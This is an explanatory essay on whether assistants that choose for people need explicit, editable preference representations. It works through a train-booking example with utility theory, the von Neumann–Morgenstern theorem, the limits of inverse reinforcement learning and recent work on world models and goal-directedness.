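# Whether systems that assist or decide for people need explicit representations of preferences

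## What a preference is, and what makes its representation explicit

A system that advises a person, or decides for a person, has to reflect in some way what that person wants. Designers can do this in two broad ways. They can give the system an explicit preference representation, which is a distinct part that encodes what someone prefers, that people can read and change, and that the system uses to select its actions. Or they can fit the system's behaviour to data, such as a record of past choices, without any part that represents preferences. Recommender systems and personal assistants exist in both forms. The question is whether an explicit representation is ever necessary and, where it is not, when it is worth building. Much depends on what "preference" and "explicit" mean, and "explicit" is harder to define.

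### Assisting a choice and making it

Two research fields build software of this kind. Multiple criteria decision aiding, a branch of operations research, helps people compare options that differ in several respects. Preference learning, a branch of machine learning, infers models of preferences from data. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) describes the goal of both fields as building models that either help a person choose, sort or rank options or act autonomously on the person's behalf.

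A train-booking assistant can help a traveller choose or decide for them. When it helps, it shows a ranked list of trains and the traveller buys a ticket. If the ranking is poor, the traveller has to scroll more, but can still consider information the software lacks, such as that a friend is on the slower train. When it decides, it buys the ticket itself and forwards the confirmation, so nobody adds that missing information before the money is spent.

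The two fields also differ over whether preferences exist before the analysis begins. According to Hüllermeier and Słowiński, analysts in decision aiding assume that a person forms preferences during the process, with the analyst's help. Researchers in preference learning treat the data as evidence of a pattern that already exists, usually across a whole population, and they want a model that does well on average. The decision-aiding view is hard to apply to software that buys tickets unattended, because the traveller is not present to work out what matters. The software must act on preferences formed earlier, or on a guess.

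### Preferences, utility functions and policies

A preference is a comparative attitude in which a person ranks one option or outcome above, below or level with another. Suppose the assistant finds two trains. Option A costs 60 euros and takes 3 hours, and option B costs 90 euros and takes 2 hours. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Anyone who likes low prices and short journeys would prefer B to a third train that costs 95 euros and takes two and a half hours, because B dominates it. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so to choose between them the assistant needs to reflect something about this particular traveller.

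*Preferences*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "at least as good as" as the basic relation. If A is at least as good as B for the traveller, but B is not at least as good as A, the traveller strictly prefers A. If each is at least as good as the other, the traveller is indifferent. Theorists usually add two requirements. *Completeness* means that for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. *Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

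Real people violate both completeness and transitivity. A traveller who has never compared a night train with a flight may have no ranking of them, and does not need one if some other option beats both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences: those that reflection would close in exactly one way, those that the person could close in several ways, and those that stay open because the merits of the options have no common measure. Transitivity can fail when differences are too small to notice. In the encyclopedia's example, 1,000 cups of coffee stand in a row, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker cannot tell neighbouring cups apart, yet clearly prefers the first to the last. Similarly, a traveller may be indifferent to each extra minute on a train but still object to an extra hour.

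A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. In the train case a simple candidate needs one fact about the traveller, the value *v* of an hour in euros:

total cost = price + *v* × hours

The utility of a train is the negative of its total cost. At 20 euros an hour, A costs 120 euros in total and B costs 130, so A has the higher utility. At 40 euros an hour, A costs 180 and B costs 170, so B has the higher utility. At 30 euros an hour, both cost 150, so their utilities are equal.

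Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani (2014) point out in *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence* that a numerical representation of purely ordinal preferences is not unique, so utilities of 1 and 0 would rank the two trains just as well as −120 and −130. The figure of 20 euros an hour, however, is a substantial assumption. Hüllermeier and Słowiński interpret the weights in such a sum as substitution rates, meaning how much of one criterion makes up for a loss on another, and a weighted sum requires the rate to stay constant over the whole range. A traveller who would pay 20 euros to avoid the third hour on a train must then pay exactly 20 euros to avoid the ninth, which would not be true of many travellers.

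What a person prefers can depend on their plans and circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they plan to keep warm or build a shelter. Similarly, an hour on a train is a loss to one passenger and a useful hour of work to another, or to the same passenger on another day. Many of the preferences people state also don't compare complete options. "I prefer direct trains" compares a property with its absence, and doesn't specify what to choose when the direct train costs 50 euros more. The encyclopedia calls preferences between things that don't exclude one another *combinative*. For example, if we know only that a person prefers having a dog to having a cat, we don't know how they feel about having both.

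A policy is the rule, written or learned, by which a system picks an action in each situation. "Add 20 euros per hour of travel to each train's fare and book the train with the lowest total" is a policy that uses a utility function. "Book the slower of two trains if it saves more than 20 euros for each extra hour" is a policy that computes no utility, but it makes the same choice between a slower and a faster train, except in ties. Learned behaviour is a mapping from situations to actions fitted to data, with no separate part that encodes preferences. For example, a programmer might train a neural network on 300 of a traveller's past bookings to predict the booking from that day's timetable, then let the network choose future trains.

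If the traveller has always chosen as though an hour were worth 20 euros, and the network has learned this well, all of these assistants book option A, and an observer who sees only the booking cannot tell them apart. The observer can, however, learn about the traveller from the traveller's own bookings. If the traveller buys A over B, and total cost is the right model, then *v* is at most 30. Only further choices, or a question to the traveller, would narrow it down. A preference inferred from a choice is a *revealed* preference, and one that a person reports when asked is a *stated* preference.

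### How the question arose

Early planning programs in AI worked towards goals, conditions that an outcome either meets or fails. The goal of reaching Lyon by noon does not help to choose between two trains that both arrive in time. For such choices, researchers turned to decision theory, which compares outcomes by their numerical utilities. But people rarely describe their wishes in numbers, and are more comfortable with general remarks such as "I would rather travel in the morning". Much of the work that followed developed languages in which people could state preferences and programs could reason with them.

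By 2004 this work had enough followers for a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science meeting centre. The organisers' summary, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Preferences* (2004), notes that researchers in databases, AI, decision theory and philosophy all used the notion of preference but had had little contact with one another. The topics ranged from specifying and eliciting preferences (eliciting means finding them out by asking questions) to recommendation systems, and the last one listed was "Alternatives to preferences". Workshops followed in Edinburgh in 2005 and Riva del Garda in 2006, and Pigozzi and colleagues record a run of special journal issues and conferences over the next decade. Their survey also states the field's shared assumption that interactive systems "need to elicit and satisfy the user's preferences" if their recommendations are to be truly satisfactory.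 Hüllermeier and Słowiński add that preferences interest AI researchers because they let people specify what they want in a declarative and intelligible way, without spelling out how to get it.

The challenge from learned behaviour predates most of these events. Maes (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, described software modelled on a personal assistant that learned by observing and imitating the user, by receiving feedback when it acted wrongly, and by training on hypothetical examples from the user. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to rewards, and memory-based learning, in which a program stores past situations and looks up the ones most like the present. One prototype scheduled meetings. With such a design, nobody has to write down that the user dislikes early meetings. In 1995 MIT News contrasted learning agents with agents that users program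 themselves, which are "only as smart as their users make them". The survey *Interface agents* describes the same shift across the field, from static, hand-crafted user models in the 1980s to dynamic models based on behaviour in the 1990s.

Hüllermeier and Słowiński note that acquiring preferences by hand becomes a bottleneck when options are many and complex. Learning preferences from data can relieve it, and their field shows that learned preferences can still be explicit. For example, a program can estimate from past bookings that the traveller values an hour at 20 euros, store the 20 under a label, and consult it for each new trip. This preference is both learned and explicit, because explicitness depends on how the system represents a preference rather than how it acquired it.

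### What "explicit" means

The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. But Dennett reported that nothing in the program, at any level, amounted to the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

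Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, analyzes this case by first moving the question from the text of the program to the running system. Even if the queen is never mentioned in the program's text, the system may construct the goal of deploying it during play, for example by following a general rule to deploy whichever piece currently has the highest rating. The designer's remark would then be literally right but not very interesting. The puzzling case is a system in which no such goal appears at any moment. Cummins argues that the information can still be in the system, and shows several ways this happens.

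A preference can be implicit in the order of a program's operations. A fault-finding program, for example, might check a circuit's capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Whenever it checks the capacitors, the power supply is fine, and the program relies on this fact without storing it. A chess program could develop its habit of bringing the queen out early in a similar way. If it considers low-value pieces first and turns to the others only when it finds no acceptable move, and its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, it will move its queen far too soon. A booking assistant that searches below 70 euros first and stops at the first hit would similarly favour cheap trains.

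Information can also lie partly in the surroundings. Cummins describes directions to a house that consist of turns and a parked car as a landmark. They lead to the right door without containing its address, as long as the car stays where it is. Similarly, an assistant that always books the top search result will satisfy a thrifty traveller if the website lists the cheapest train first. If the website starts to list the fastest train first, the assistant will no longer favour cheap trains, even though it hasn't changed.

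The remaining possibility is an instruction that the system executes but does not represent. A chess program might contain the line "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins says such a program no more believes the rule than a rubber band believes that it should stretch when pulled. The program cannot use the rule as a premise in reasoning or weigh evidence for or against it. This would change if the same rule were an entry in the program's memory. Likewise, a programmer can put the threshold of 20 euros an hour in the booking code or in a settings file that the code reads, and the bookings will be the same. Cummins adds that in expert systems the distinction matters only if the system is supposed to alter its own rules. For a booking assistant, it also matters to a traveller who wants to alter them.

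The chess case may not concern preferences, since the designer spoke of what the program *thinks*. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, finds it clearer to say that the program has a tacit desire to get its queen out early. On this account, a system tacitly desires whatever its behaviour has the function of bringing about, provided no internal state has the function of eliciting that behaviour. This brings the case closer to preference, but it fits the example badly. In Cummins's description, the early queen is an unintended side effect of the control flow, so it is hard to see how getting the queen out could be the behaviour's function. Booking software raises the same doubt. If it regularly picks cheap trains, that may serve the traveller's wishes or may be an accident of the search order, and the pattern alone does not show which.

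Chandler quotes Dennett's 1982 definition, which says that information is explicit in a system if and only if a physically structured object is in the functionally relevant place, the object has an interpretation, and the system has some mechanism for reading it. Kirsh's *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) challenged structural definitions like this one, and Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005) reconstructs the argument. Printed words, the usual model of explicit information, are in a definite place, keep their meaning when moved, and have a determinate meaning that is directly available to anyone who knows the language. Kirsh gave most weight to availability. On this view, explicitness concerns "how quickly information can be accessed", and the limit is constant time, so an item must not take longer to read as it grows. The numeral 5 and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125"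 stand for the same number, but a reader has to do a calculation to get the number from the phrase.

A strict reading of this limit would exclude much of ordinary language, the model with which the argument began, because long sentences take longer to understand than short ones. Steiner objects instead that the account confuses how a system stores information with what the system can do with it. In a neural network, knowledge is spread over connection weights, the adjustable numbers that link its units, and a single weight helps to store many things. If being readily usable were enough, all of that knowledge would count as explicit. Steiner therefore requires a distinct structure whose function is to carry the content. This structure may share some of its units with other structures, but it may not coincide entirely with another one.

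This dispute is about minds, so a designer of booking software doesn't need to resolve it. Separate storage and ready access are both worth having in an assistant, and the designer can check for each on its own.

### Four tests

The discussion yields four questions to ask of any encoding of preferences.

*Is it a distinct part of the system?* Dennett's structured object and the distinct structure that Steiner requires both suggest this criterion. An engineer must be able to point to something in the system and say that the traveller's preferences are there.

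*Can a person read it?* The philosophers ask whether the information is available to the *system*, but a traveller who wants to check an assistant, or an auditor who has to, also needs access to it. A person can have access when the system does not. Cummins notes that a chess program's source file may sit on a disk where the interpreter (the software that runs the program) reads it, while the chess system itself has no access to its own rules. A programmer can read that file too.

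*Can someone change it alone?* Someone can change a well-separated preference without changing the rest of what the system represents. For example, after a pay rise the traveller changes 20 euros an hour to 40, and the assistant switches from A to B. Its knowledge of timetables and the traveller's other preferences stay the same.

*Does it cause the choice?* An entry in memory affects a choice only if control passes to it, as Cummins observes of rules. Dennett's definition accordingly requires that the entry be in the functionally relevant place and that the system have a mechanism for reading it. Suppose a settings page shows "prefers fast trains" while a separate routine books the cheapest one. The entry is distinct, legible and easy to edit, but it has no effect on the bookings. One can test for this by changing the entry and seeing whether the bookings change.

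The table applies these questions to six encodings. A weight vector is a list of numbers, one for each criterion; here it would be 1 for each euro and 20 for each hour. A CP-net is a graph of conditional statements such as "if I travel in the morning, I prefer a direct train". A neural reward model is a learned function that scores a system's outputs so that developers can train the system or select among its outputs. A user embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a recommender system learns for each user. A written profile is a description of someone's preferences in ordinary language that a system reads before it acts. The last encoding is a policy trained by imitation, such as the network fitted to 300 bookings.

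| Encoding | Distinct part? | Can a person read it? | Can someone change it alone? | Does it cause the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight vector | Yes | Yes, if the criteria have clear names | Yes, one weight at a time | Yes, through the weighted sum |
| CP-net | Yes | Yes, while it is small | Yes, one statement at a time | Yes, though it may leave some options unranked |
| Neural reward model | Yes, a separate function | No, only its scores | Not one preference at a time; retraining may shift other scores | Yes when it selects outputs; only indirectly when it serves in training |
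| User embedding | Yes | No, its positions have no names | As a whole, but rarely one preference at a time | Yes, as an input to the scoring |
| Written profile | Yes | Yes | Yes, one sentence at a time | Only if the system follows it |
| Policy trained by imitation | No | No | No, retraining alters the whole mapping | The policy does, but no separate part of it stands for preferences |

The neural reward model is the hardest case to classify as simply explicit or implicit. Engineers can copy it, detach it and run it alone, so it is clearly a separate component. But if it scores option A at 0.7 and option B at 0.4, the traveller learns only that A ranks higher, not why. The traveller can find out more by raising the price of A in small steps until the two scores meet. If they meet at 70 euros, the model is treating the extra hour as worth 20 euros, because the slower train is then 20 euros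 cheaper. The traveller has to repeat the test for a longer journey, because a neural network may value an hour differently there. The model contains this information in the way that "the fifth root of 3125" specifies 5, and the work needed to extract it is a rough measure of how far it is from explicit. *Explicitness with psychological ground* defends a compatible position, in which explicitness is continuous but still has some structural requirement.

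When developers use a reward model only in training, it shapes the policy but has no direct causal role in the policy's later decisions. Editing the reward model afterwards changes no bookings until the developers train the policy again.

The other answers in the table also depend on circumstances. Named weights are easy to interpret when there are two of them, but hard when there are two hundred on overlapping criteria, because the effect of each depends on what the others already count. A user embedding is opaque, but a company can reset it or swap it for another user's, and the recommendations will change accordingly.

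Written profiles have a different weakness, which is that they can be easy to read and still lack the determinate meaning that made words seem like the standard example of explicit information. "I don't mind a slower train if it saves real money" is easier to read than any weight vector, but it does not decide between A and B, because it leaves open whether 30 euros is real money. Whether a language model acts on the sentence at all has to be tested by experiment.

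One can still say that the imitation policy "prefers cheap trains", just as the designer said that the rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description may be accurate and may predict the next booking well, but it gives the traveller nothing to edit. Many assistants combine several of these encodings. For example, an assistant that reads a written profile before booking may store the traveller's preference for direct trains in a sentence that anyone can correct, while its own tendency to choose the first search result isn't located in any particular part of the system.

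## The argument that good choices require represented preferences

An argument from decision theory seems to show that any system able to choose well for someone must contain an explicit representation of that person's preferences. It has three steps:

1. A system that serves a person well chooses coherently on that person's behalf.
2. Coherent choices can be described as maximising a utility function.
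3. So the system must contain a representation of that function.

The argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises, although the claim about coherence is roughly right and the claim about utility is a theorem once "coherent" is defined exactly. If the argument worked, learned behaviour alone would not be enough for good choices. A network trained on 300 past bookings would either serve the traveller badly or contain a utility function.

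### What incoherent choices cost

The usual argument for coherence is the money pump, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap for a stamp she prefers. She enters a shop with A. The dealer swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she came with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again.

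Booking software can acquire a cycle of preferences without anyone intending it if it compares trains two at a time and picks whichever is better on at least two of three criteria.

| Train | Price | Duration | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 60 euros | 4 hours | 1 |
| Midday | 70 euros | 2 hours | 2 |
| Evening | 80 euros | 3 hours | 0 |

The morning train beats the midday train on price and changes, the midday train beats the evening train on price and duration, and the evening train beats the morning train on duration and changes. If the operator allows rebooking for 5 euros, an assistant that holds the morning ticket will switch to the evening train, then to the midday train, then back to the morning train. The fare differences cancel out, so the traveller has paid 15 euros in fees to end up with the original ticket. Adding the fee to the price of each new ticket doesn't prevent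 this, because the same train still wins each comparison.

The money pump assumes that the goods can be combined with money and that each preferred exchange is worth some non-zero sum to the chooser. Critics object that the argument derives preferences over stamps with payments from preferences over stamps alone. A collector might pay 10 cents for a single exchange but refuse the same exchange as the third in a series. Remembering past exchanges is only a partial defence. If the booking assistant refuses to return to any ticket it has given up, it stops after two changes. The traveller has then lost 10 euros and holds the midday ticket, which the assistant ranks below the original one. To avoid any loss, the assistant would have to look ahead and decline the first exchange.

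Another argument for coherence is that preferences should guide choice. When all three trains are on sale at once, the assistant prefers another train to whichever one it books, so something other than its preferences, such as the order of the search results, has to determine the choice. This is a good argument against cycles, but it does not establish full transitivity. If strict preferences contain no cycle, every finite menu has at least one option to which no other is preferred. The coffee drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar, for example, violates transitivity but can still choose a cup.

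An assistant also does not need complete preferences to protect a traveller from losing money. Suppose the traveller cannot rank slow train A against fast train B, whether A costs 60 euros or 65. An assistant that accepts any exchange not ranked as worse could swap A at 60 euros for B, and then B for A at 65, losing 5 euros. It can prevent this loss without ranking A against B if it never accepts an option that is worse than one it has already given up.

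Sometimes a person's own preferences are incoherent. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined someone with a medical device that has 1,001 settings. Each step up adds a negligible amount of pain and pays 10,000 dollars, and no step can be reversed. Every step looks worth taking, but the person eventually reaches a setting so painful that they would gladly give up the fortune to return to zero. An assistant that approved every step would follow the person's preference between each pair of adjacent settings but serve them badly. A coherent assistant would stop somewhere, but coherence doesn't determine where. Coherence rules out certain losses, but it doesn't guarantee good service even in ordinary cases, since an assistant that always books the most expensive train is coherent.

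### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem behind the second step. It concerns choices between *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A train with a tight connection is a lottery in this sense, because the passenger may arrive on time, arrive an hour late or be stranded overnight. Let L ≽ M mean that lottery L is at least as good as lottery M for the chooser. The theorem has four axioms, which must hold for all lotteries L, M and N:

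- *Completeness:* L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- *Transitivity:* if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Continuity:* if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then there is a probability *p* at which the chooser is indifferent between M and the lottery *p*L + (1 − *p*)N, which yields L with probability *p* and N otherwise.
- *Independence:* for every probability *p* above 0, L ≽ M if and only if *p*L + (1 − *p*)N ≽ *p*M + (1 − *p*)N. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one does not change their order.

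A chooser's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, giving each outcome a number, such that

L ≽ M if and only if E[*u*(L)] ≥ E[*u*(M)]

where E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The function is unique except that one can add a constant to it or multiply it by a positive number.

The proof shows how to construct *u*. The best outcome, arriving on time, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, being stranded overnight, gets 0. The utility of arriving an hour late depends on which gamble between these two the traveller finds exactly as good as certainly arriving an hour late. If that gamble is a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 10 per cent chance of being stranded, arriving an hour late has a utility of 0.9. Suppose one train arrives on time with a probability of 70 per cent and otherwise an hour late, so its expected utility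 is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. Another arrives on time with a probability of 95 per cent and otherwise strands the passenger, so its expected utility is 0.95. The traveller should take the first train. If arriving an hour late had a utility of only 0.5, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the first train's expected utility would be 0.85 and the traveller should take the second. Under risk, therefore, the utilities have to express more than the order of the outcomes.

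The theorem doesn't cover people who can't compare some options. Their preferences violate the completeness axiom, and no single function can represent them, because a function gives every option a number and any two numbers can be compared. The economist Efe Ok and others have developed representations that use a set of functions instead. One option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high a number. If a traveller can say only that an hour is worth between 20 and 40 euros, the set contains a function for each value in that range. Some of these functions rank train A (60 euros, 3 hours) above train B (90 euros, 2 hours) and others rank it below, so the two are unranked. All of them rank B above a train that costs 95 euros and takes 2.5 hours. An assistant built this way needs another rule for unranked pairs, such as asking the traveller.

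Real people don't reliably satisfy the other axioms either, and they disagree about whether they should. In the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries, many people violate independence. Participants in a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky disagreed about what was rational in such cases, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer (cited in Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). So an assistant that satisfies all four axioms may be more coherent than the traveller it serves, and its designer has to decide which of the traveller's choices to overrule.

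Designers who use reinforcement learning often make a stronger assumption, known as the reward hypothesis, that a goal amounts to maximising the total reward received step by step. According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), recent theoretical work suggests that this format cannot fully express every meaningful goal. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not support the reward hypothesis, because the outcomes it covers can be whole journeys or whole lives.

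### A lookup table that chooses well

The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but not that the chooser contains or computes it. The reference article *Decision Theory* states that rational decision makers "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility".

A lookup table for choosing between trains is a counterexample to the third step. A programmer lists every fare up to 200 euros in whole euros and every duration up to 10 hours in quarter-hours, which gives 8,000 possible trains and 64 million ordered pairs. For each pair, the programmer works out which train has the lower total cost when travel time is valued at 20 euros an hour, stores the answer as a single bit, and deletes the formula. The table takes up 8 megabytes. Its choices maximise a utility function, but the value of an hour isn't stored anywhere in the table. To raise that value to 40 euros, someone would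 have to flip every entry in which the slower train saves between 20 and 40 euros per extra hour.

A table of choices between pairs can fairly be read as an explicit representation of preferences, since each entry has the form "A over B", although it represents a ranking and not the function that the argument was meant to establish. This reading is less natural for a table that maps whole timetables to bookings, where each entry records only which train to book. If recording an action is enough to represent a preference, every policy represents preferences. The conclusion is then true but useless, because it no longer distinguishes an assistant with a settings file from a network trained on past bookings.

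A utility function can fit any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction assigns a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy takes in a situation and 0 to every other action. The policy maximises this reward, which is the lookup table in another notation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a utility function can fit even an agent that acts at random. They conclude that such a fit is no evidence of what an agent has learned about its environment. It is no evidence of stored preferences either.

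The lookup table and the formula would make the same bookings, though they are built very differently. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes a distinction, taken from linguistics and logic, between the form of a goal representation and its meaning. A good assistant's choices limit what its preferences can mean but not what form they take, and the form determines whether a traveller can read or edit them.

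A lookup table would be impractically large. With ten trains in each timetable, it would need about 10³⁹ entries, so any real assistant has to use the pattern behind them. A formula containing the number 20 does this compactly. A trained neural network also does this, but it may spread the pattern over many connection weights, so that no separate part represents the value of an hour.

### Are preferences summaries of choices or causes of them?

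Economists and philosophers disagree about what a person's utility function describes. On the behaviourist view, preferences are summaries of choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a version of this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), arguing that economic models predict choices without making assumptions about the brain, so evidence about the brain cannot refute them.

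On the mentalist view, preferences are states of mind that help explain choices. Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), treats a preference as an overall comparative evaluation and stresses that choices also depend on beliefs. A traveller who buys a ticket for the slow train because she wrongly believes the fast one is cancelled has not shown that she prefers slow trains. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), compare preferences to electrons, which scientists accept as real although nobody observes them directly.

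Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) replies to the objection about beliefs. She accepts that economists must take some account of the chooser's mind when they describe the options. On this approach, the traveller with the false belief chose between the slow train and no train. But she maintains that the preference itself can still be a pattern in choices.

A designer with behaviourist views treats the purchase history as the evidence that counts, and thinks an assistant that would reproduce the traveller's choices in every situation leaves out nothing about their preferences. This view also makes preferences complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that if preferences merely represent choices, and the person has to choose, then the person always has a preference. A traveller who buys train A after an hour of hesitation therefore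 prefers A. A mentalist designer would allow that the traveller may have had no preference, and would have a reason to record the gap and ask about it later. A mentalist also thinks an assistant can predict every purchase correctly and still be wrong about what the traveller prefers. This matters in practice because people sometimes choose against their own wishes.

The mentalist view doesn't support the third step, because it concerns the traveller's mind and not the assistant's memory. Even if real preferences cause a traveller's purchases, an assistant may still serve the traveller well by following precedent, as a new secretary might keep a manager's diary by copying last year's. Mentalism does provide a standard for judging an explicit representation once someone has built it, which is whether it matches the traveller's real preferences.

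### From choices back to preferences

Designers who want an explicit representation of preferences often have to infer it from behaviour, but the same choice can fit many different preferences. Under the total-cost formula, a traveller strictly prefers A to B only if 60 + 3*v* is less than 90 + 2*v*, where *v* is the value of an hour in euros. Choosing A on that basis shows only that *v* is below 30, so values of 2 and 29 fit equally well. If the same traveller later pays 15 euros more to arrive an hour earlier, *v* must be at least 15 but below 30.

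How fast the range shrinks depends on which choices one observes. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack reaches a threshold *c*, which reflects how the doctor weighs the two possible mistakes. A doctor whose threshold is 10 per cent counts a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as a needless treatment. An observer can find the threshold by watching where the decisions switch. The number of decisions needed to locate it within a margin ε is proportional to 1/(*p*ε), where *p* measures how often cases close to the threshold occur. When every case is clear-cut, *p* is zero and no number of observations is enough, because all doctors would make the same decisions. Similarly,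 an observer learns a lot about how much a traveller values an hour from a choice between two nearly tied trains, but nothing from seeing the traveller reject a train that is both slower and more expensive.

The problem is worse for behaviour that unfolds over many steps. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified its central difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, since, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, it makes all policies optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible heuristic, but the observed behaviour does not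 imply that choice.

More data does not necessarily help, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch start from this fact in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* and propose a solution for agents with *entropy regularisation*, which choose partly at random but take better actions more often. How often these agents choose each action then gives information about the strength of their preferences. A traveller who strictly maximises buys a ticket for train A every time, whether A is slightly better or much better, while one who randomises might buy it six times in ten if it is slightly better and nine times in ten if it is much better.

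Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines *partial identifiability* as having several rewards that are equally plausible given the feedback. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward learned to compute an optimal policy needs only to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. For the choice between A and B, any *v* from 15 to just under 30 will do. The range becomes a problem if another train costs 20 euros more and saves an hour.

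Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more serious ambiguity. They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which stands for all the rationality, habits and biases that turn the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. A traveller who always books the cheapest train may like saving money and be good at it, may be indifferent to everything and book cheap trains out of habit, or may hate saving money and systematically choose the option they like least. Further observation cannot separate these accounts, because they all predict the same bookings.

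Scientists usually break such ties in favour of the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates a planner and a reward together, and found that this measure favours the wrong candidates. The shortest programs include degenerate ones, such as a reward of zero with a planner that just executes the observed policy. For any reasonable account, reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a little extra code, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. The proof about degenerate accounts depends on using a reasonable programming language. That realistic accounts of human bias are considerably longer is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments. For example, a realistic account would have to specify how much an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for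 chocolate and how much for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must bring *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about each other's preferences because they share many of these assumptions. A designer can build an assistant that copies the traveller's policy without separating wishes from mistakes, though the assistant will reproduce both. To represent a preference explicitly when the traveller's own behaviour serves it badly, the designer must first decide which bookings were mistakes.

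### What capable agents must contain

The lookup table shows that good choices do not logically require a stored utility function. A weaker claim could still be true, namely that any agent capable enough to handle many different tasks must carry certain information. Richens and colleagues proved a result of this kind about knowledge of the world. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, and picks actions in an environment that it fully observes. They assume that for every goal of up to *n* steps the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Then one can work out from the agent's choices alone the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

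√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a train connection holds nine times in ten, the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and δ is 0.1. The estimate is then within about 0.06 of the true probability of 0.9.

The method is to offer the agent choices between two incompatible goals. In the train case, an experimenter asks it to attempt the connection 20 times and to commit in advance either to "at most *k* successes" or to "more than *k*". A competent agent chooses "more than 17" over "at most 17", but "at most 18" over "more than 18". From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the connection usually holds about 18 times in 20. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered good models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But the theorem does not extend to *myopic* agents, which pursue only the immediate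 result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal even if its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities.

This theorem is about beliefs, not preferences. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive a world model from a policy and a goal, so the experimenter supplies the goal. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent has goals of its own or keeps any record of a goal after the task. The proof establishes that the policy encodes the information in the world model, but the model need not be a distinct part of the agent. Richens and colleagues also state that the proof does not show the agent using the model to plan.

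*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that they observe only in part, but the goals still come from outside. Randomising agents still have to learn about their environment, although the estimate one can extract from them is worse, and δ has to be below one half.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square. They trained probes, small models that predict a fact from a network's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. This is evidence that the model represented the goal internally, but the researchers had just shown it that goal in its input,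 so the result leaves open whether the model stores lasting preferences.

The behavioural half of the same study illustrates how hard it is to infer goals from actions. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the agent collected it in 67.3 per cent of runs. One could describe this as a mild preference for keys or as a recurring mistake, and it is impossible to tell which from the moves alone. Arghal and colleagues argue that research on goals has to examine internal representations as well as behaviour.

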